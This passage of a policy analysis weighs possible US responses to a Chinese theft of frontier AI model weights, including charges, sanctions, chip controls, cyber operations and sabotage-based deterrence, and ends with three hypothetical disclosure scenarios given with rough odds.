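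Officials could also describe the model as a weapon. Frontier models find software flaws faster than most human experts, and Lohn said the companies developing them also held lists of thousands of undisclosed flaws, which a thief might take too. On 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency warned that discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to the encryption that protects financial and government systems. A stolen model able to make such discoveries could do harm that stolen personnel files could not.

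The United States might not treat a theft of model weights as an attack. In 2014 prosecutors charged Su Bin, a Chinese businessman who had helped military hackers steal data on the C-17 transport plane and two American fighter jets. He was arrested in Canada, pleaded guilty in 2016 and went to prison. Washington treated the theft as a crime by an individual. The comparison is imperfect because China still had to build the aircraft, while a stolen model works as soon as someone loads it onto suitable machines.

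Officials could choose among the three descriptions. After SolarWinds, they cited the risk of disruption to justify punishing spying, and a stolen model with hacking skills would make that argument easier. A president who wanted to protect a trade deal could call the same theft espionage, as Trump in effect did over Salt Typhoon.

### The responses one by one

Criminal charges would be the easiest response to justify. The Economic Espionage Act makes it a crime to steal trade secrets for the benefit of a foreign government, with prison terms of up to 15 years. Weights fit the law much better than a model's answers do, because the developer keeps them secret. The law protects only owners who take reasonable measures to guard their secrets. Defence lawyers might point to the low security ratings, but reasonable measures do not have to be good enough to stop an intelligence service. Charges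 would not affect the stolen copy, and Beijing might suspend cooperation in response, as it did in 2014 when it pulled out of a joint working group on hacking after the United States indicted five Chinese officers.

Treasury sanctions have a clear legal basis. Officials would not have to prove a commercial purpose under Biden's 2025 revision of the executive order on hackers. A separate 2023 law requires penalties on foreigners who take part in significant trade-secret theft, though the president can waive them in the national interest. The State Department used that law in October 2026 against five Chinese firms linked to former Google engineer Linwei Ding, whom a jury had convicted under the Economic Espionage Act. Just Security notes that sanctions can rest on evidence that stays classified, which would protect intelligence sources but leave the public with little proof.

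Sanctions would barely affect a hacking contractor in Chengdu, but they would affect an AI company with foreign customers and investors. If that company had published a model built from the stolen one, American businesses might already be using it, and the Treasury would have to tell them whether they could continue. Sanctions on the Ministry of State Security would send the strongest political message, but Trump's officials have already shelved that idea once to protect a trade truce.

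**The Entity List** would be quicker to use against a Chinese developer, because the standard of proof is low and officials could revive the listings they have already approved for DeepSeek and other firms. A listing would also make American cloud companies check their dealings with the developer. The list's main weakness is that unlisted Chinese developers could still build on any methods or weights a listed company had published.

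**Tighter chip rules** would come closest to limiting what the thief could do with the model. The government could impose them without saying who was responsible, as it did in November 2026 when it restricted remote access to advanced chips. The rules could not stop China's government from running the stolen model for its hackers, because that would take only a few dozen chips, which no export rule will keep from it. They could make it harder to run thousands of copies, sell the model widely or train a successor. Lohn said that Chinese companies had smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, and that by April China had bought none of the chips Washington had recently allowed it to buy. Tighter rules would also reduce American chipmakers' sales and might speed up China's efforts to make its own chips.

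**Hacking to delete the copies** would appeal to anyone who wanted the weights back. The military could rely on its 2018 authority to disrupt Chinese hacking campaigns, but it would probably have to act within hours. Thieves often move stolen files through rented servers first, and police could seize any in the United States or an allied country. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized internet domains that a Chinese contractor's hackers had used to scan networks and hide their traffic, Lee reports. Once the weights were on a disconnected drive in Beijing, an American operation could delete some copies but could never confirm that it had found them all. It would gain little and would reveal American access to Chinese networks.

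**Sabotage of the rival's AI projects** would aim to limit its use of the stolen model. Hackers could corrupt training runs, tamper with software or damage the power and cooling systems of data centres. The 2018 authority might cover the milder operations, and the president can approve covert action separately. Damaging equipment could count as a use of force under international law, while copying a file generally does not. China could retaliate against American data centres, which are easier to find than stolen weights, and its Volt Typhoon hackers have already broken into American power and water systems.

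### "AI 2027" and the proposal for deterrence by sabotage

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, the best-known scenario involving a theft of model weights. In it, China steals an American company's most advanced model, Agent-2, in February 2027. An AI system that monitors the company's network notices an unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. The president adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team and authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, a fictional Chinese developer.

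The president retaliates because he believes AI will decide which country dominates, and his decision does not depend on a public outcry. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has moved much of its computing power to a guarded site with no outside connections. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

The American record partly supports this. Washington has reportedly used secret cyber operations against Chinese hackers, and a covert response to a covert theft would let both governments avoid a public confrontation. But in the publicized cases, the United States is not known to have answered the theft of information with a destructive attack. The scenario's retaliation is plausible mainly if officials come to believe that a few months' lead in AI matters more than trade, minerals and avoiding war. Trump's handling of China in 2026 suggests that he did not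 yet believe that.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, made sabotage part of a theory of deterrence. It argued that a state racing to build AI far beyond human ability would frighten its rivals into disabling the project first, a standoff it called "mutual assured AI malfunction". Rivals would begin with spying and covert sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks on power plants or cooling systems, and as a last resort bomb data centres. The paper recommended that governments explain these steps to each other in advance and build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

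In this theory, the AI race is what leads rivals to sabotage each other. Stealing the weights would bring China closer to the American lead, so it would have less reason to sabotage American projects out of fear. The United States would have lost part of its lead, so it would have more reason to sabotage Chinese projects. The theory also assumes that the rivals will be inside each other's networks to track each other's progress. A government that found intruders in an AI company might therefore be unable to tell whether they had come to watch, steal or sabotage.

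In a 2025 commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison between nuclear deterrence and threats to attack a rival's AI projects. Nuclear retaliation would follow an unmistakable attack, whereas a government carrying out a threat against an AI project would have to strike first, based on its own judgement of how dangerous the project had become. They also doubted that an attacker could reliably stop AI work that a country had spread across many sites. Other critics said rivals would know too little about each other's progress to tell when to act.

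Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied that their argument did not depend on the Cold War parallel. They argued that governments already deter each other without precise thresholds and that talks could make intentions clearer. They also thought the alternatives, an unrestrained race or trust in a rival's promises, were worse.

The American response to earlier hacks weakens the theory's claim about what governments will do. The United States held back from even modest penalties on China when it feared losing trade or diplomatic cooperation, so Beijing might reasonably doubt that it would bomb a data centre. But the theory concerns a danger to the country's survival, and none of the earlier thefts came close to posing one. Sabotage would also be a poor response to a theft that had already happened, because it could delay the thief's next model but the stolen one would keep running wherever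 the thief had enough chips.

### One theft, disclosed in three ways

Suppose that in the spring of 2027 a contractor for China's Ministry of State Security copies the weights of an American company's newest model. The ministry keeps one copy and gives another to a Chinese AI developer. The company notices the transfer three weeks later and tells the FBI, and intelligence agencies are soon confident about who did it. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has not been used in any known attack. The forecasts below are conjecture, and their odds are rough judgements based on a handful of cases that could easily change under a different president.

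#### A leak during trade talks

In the first version, reporters learn of the theft two weeks before the president is due to meet Xi. Officials confirm an investigation within days. They probably point to China within about three weeks, as they did after the OPM and Salt Typhoon stories broke. But they might wait until the meeting is over, as the government did before publishing its order against DeepSeek's products.

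In the four most publicized Chinese cases since 2015 (the OPM, Exchange, Salt Typhoon and distillation disputes), Washington announced a penalty for the conduct itself only once, when an outgoing president penalized a contractor. From that base rate of one in four, the value of the weights should raise the odds, because companies and investors would press harder than the federal employees whose files China took, but the talks should lower them. A chance of about one in four therefore still seems reasonable for an announced penalty within six months, and less than one in 20 for sanctions on the ministry.

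The government is more likely to respond with a measure that it officially justifies on other grounds. The Commerce Department might tighten chip rules again and describe the change as closing a loophole, while the president privately raises the theft with Xi. Members of Congress would question the company's executives. OPM's director lost her job after the agency was breached, while the telephone companies faced only weak rules after Salt Typhoon. The AI company would probably fare better than OPM but face new security requirements, especially since Lohn and Neuberger have already called for them.

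#### An announcement with charges

In the second version, the theft stays secret for eight months while the government builds a case. The government then unseals an indictment of the contractor's hackers and names the ministry. Because officials control the timing, they can avoid making the announcement around a summit and can coordinate with allies, as the Dutch did after catching Russian agents in The Hague.

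The charges would probably come with sanctions. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company on the same day that prosecutors announced charges against seven hackers, some of whom worked for it. In 2018 it sanctioned the North Korean programmer Park Jin Hyok on the day the charges against him were announced. The chance of same-day sanctions on the contractor is perhaps two in three. Sanctioning the Chinese AI developer that received the weights would be a harder decision, because Beijing regards its AI companies as national champions, and the chance seems about one in three. The ministry itself would very likely not be sanctioned.

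Publicity would have little influence on these penalties, because officials would have chosen them before the public learned of the theft. An outcry might still follow, with senators asking why the government had waited eight months and spared the ministry. That could lead to a second round of measures, though there was none after the Sony and SolarWinds penalties. China would probably deny everything, accuse Washington of worse and penalize a few American companies.

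#### The thief publishes the weights

In the third version, the weights appear on a file-sharing site under the name of an invented group. Within hours, thousands of people download them, including criminals, and the company's share price falls. This version is closest to the Sony hack, because the government could neither hide the theft nor control the story.

A public release is also the hardest case to explain, because it would give away the ministry's private advantage. Many specialists would therefore suspect a criminal, an activist or a disgruntled employee. China has a possible motive, though. Lohn argues that its companies compete by offering cheap, freely available models that undercut American ones, and a free copy of the best American model would undercut them faster. But it would also compete with Chinese models. The public argument over the evidence could last longer than it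 did after the Sony hack, and the FBI would need to publish more evidence than it did then.

The president would probably promise a response within days, as Obama did over the Sony hack once the dispute had drawn national attention. Officials accused Moonshot within a week of Kimi K3's release, over much less visible harm. If agencies blamed China, the odds of an announced penalty within six months might be slightly better than even. They would be around nine in ten if agencies blamed North Korea, because Washington has little trade or diplomacy with it to lose.

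A penalty would not remove copies of the stolen weights, so the government would have to spend most of its effort on defence. It would press companies to repair software before anyone used the model to attack it, and ask websites to remove the files. American start-ups might want to use the model, as many use Chinese ones, and its developer would have to sue them or ask the government to forbid its use.

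The greatest uncertainty is what other people would do with the published model. If someone used it in an attack that killed Americans, Washington would have to respond to more than a theft. In the experiment by Kreps and Das, deaths made people far more willing to support airstrikes. But the attacker might be a criminal in a third country with no link to the thief, and no earlier case shows how Washington would divide the blame between the attacker and the state that released the model.
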